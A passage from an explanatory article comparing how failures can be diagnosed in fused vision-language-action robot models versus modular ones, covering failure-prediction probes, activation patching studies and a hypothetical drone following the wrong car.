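Researchers can also skip the model's stated reasons and examine its internal numbers with a probe, a small network trained to predict something from them. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a probe that predicts whether a robot is about to fail and which of ten kinds of failure it will be. The probe takes about a tenth of a millisecond per step on a graphics processor, so it could warn an operator in time to act.

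Its predictions were much better on familiar tasks. In simulation, it identified the kind of failure up to 149% more accurately than always guessing the most common kind, and up to 79% more accurately on tasks that weren't in its training data. On a real robot with an unfamiliar task, the improvement was only 8%. The categories, such as grasping failure, placement failure and no progress, describe what goes wrong in the task but don't show whether vision or language was responsible.

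A probe can find correct information that the model didn't use. Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, studied three vision-language models that answered questions about images. In 68% to 91% of their wrong answers, the middle layers of the network contained the right answer. But replacing the numbers in whole layers never meaningfully changed the final answer. If a probe found "red sedan" in the fused network of a drone that was following a white car, this wouldn't show that the drone's vision had worked and its planning had failed. The correct information might never have reached the part that controlled the flight.

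Replacing internal numbers this way is called activation patching, and it is the closest equivalent to the replacement test for a fused model. Wulff and Cangelosi applied it to π0.5 and another VLA, GR00T N1.7. They ran each model with the original instruction and stored the numbers from each layer of the action expert. They then ran it with an altered instruction, replaced one layer's numbers with the stored ones, and measured how the error in the predicted actions changed.

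Full patching is slow, so a faster approximation was first used on every layer. Reversing a direction, such as changing "left" to "right", had some of the largest effects, mainly in the early layers. In GR00T, naming an object that wasn't in the scene had almost the same effect as using a synonym for the real one. This suggests that the model relies little on the object's name, which would be a useful warning to a developer.

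The approximation's results had a correlation of 0.95 with full patching for GR00T but only 0.09 for π0.5, so engineers would have to validate such a tool on each new model. Wulff and Cangelosi compared every predicted action with the original demonstration, so their results show where words influence the actions, but not whether the model interpreted the words correctly. Finding an influential layer also doesn't identify an ability, since one layer can contribute to several.

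### How large is the difference?

Modular systems have unreadable parts too. TiPToP sends the photograph and the instruction to a single vision-language model, which returns the labels, the boxes and the goal together. If it chooses the wrong packet of crackers, the developers can trace the failure to that model but can't easily tell whether the error was in interpreting the instruction or identifying the packet. They would have to investigate the model with the same methods they would use on a fused one, but the modular design limits how much of the system they have to investigate this way.

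Suppose a fused drone follows a white sedan after the operator says "follow the red sedan". An investigator with the model and the stored video could rerun the first decision with different instructions. If the drone still headed for the white sedan when told to follow a blue van, the words were probably having little effect. If it could follow the blue van and the car on the left when told to, but kept confusing red with white, the problem would more likely be color. These tests can suggest which ability failed, but they take several reruns, and chance could affect the results unless the drone had stored the random noise from which it computed its actions. With the modular drone, an investigator could find a dropped "red" by reading one line of the log.

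Fusing the modules hurts the operator more than the investigator, because nobody can run these tests while the car is driving away. The operator of a fused drone would have no command preview to help them notice the missing word, and no box to accept before takeoff. But if the drone started out following the right car and later switched to a similar one, the operator of a modular drone would have little advantage, because none of its three artifacts would show the switch.
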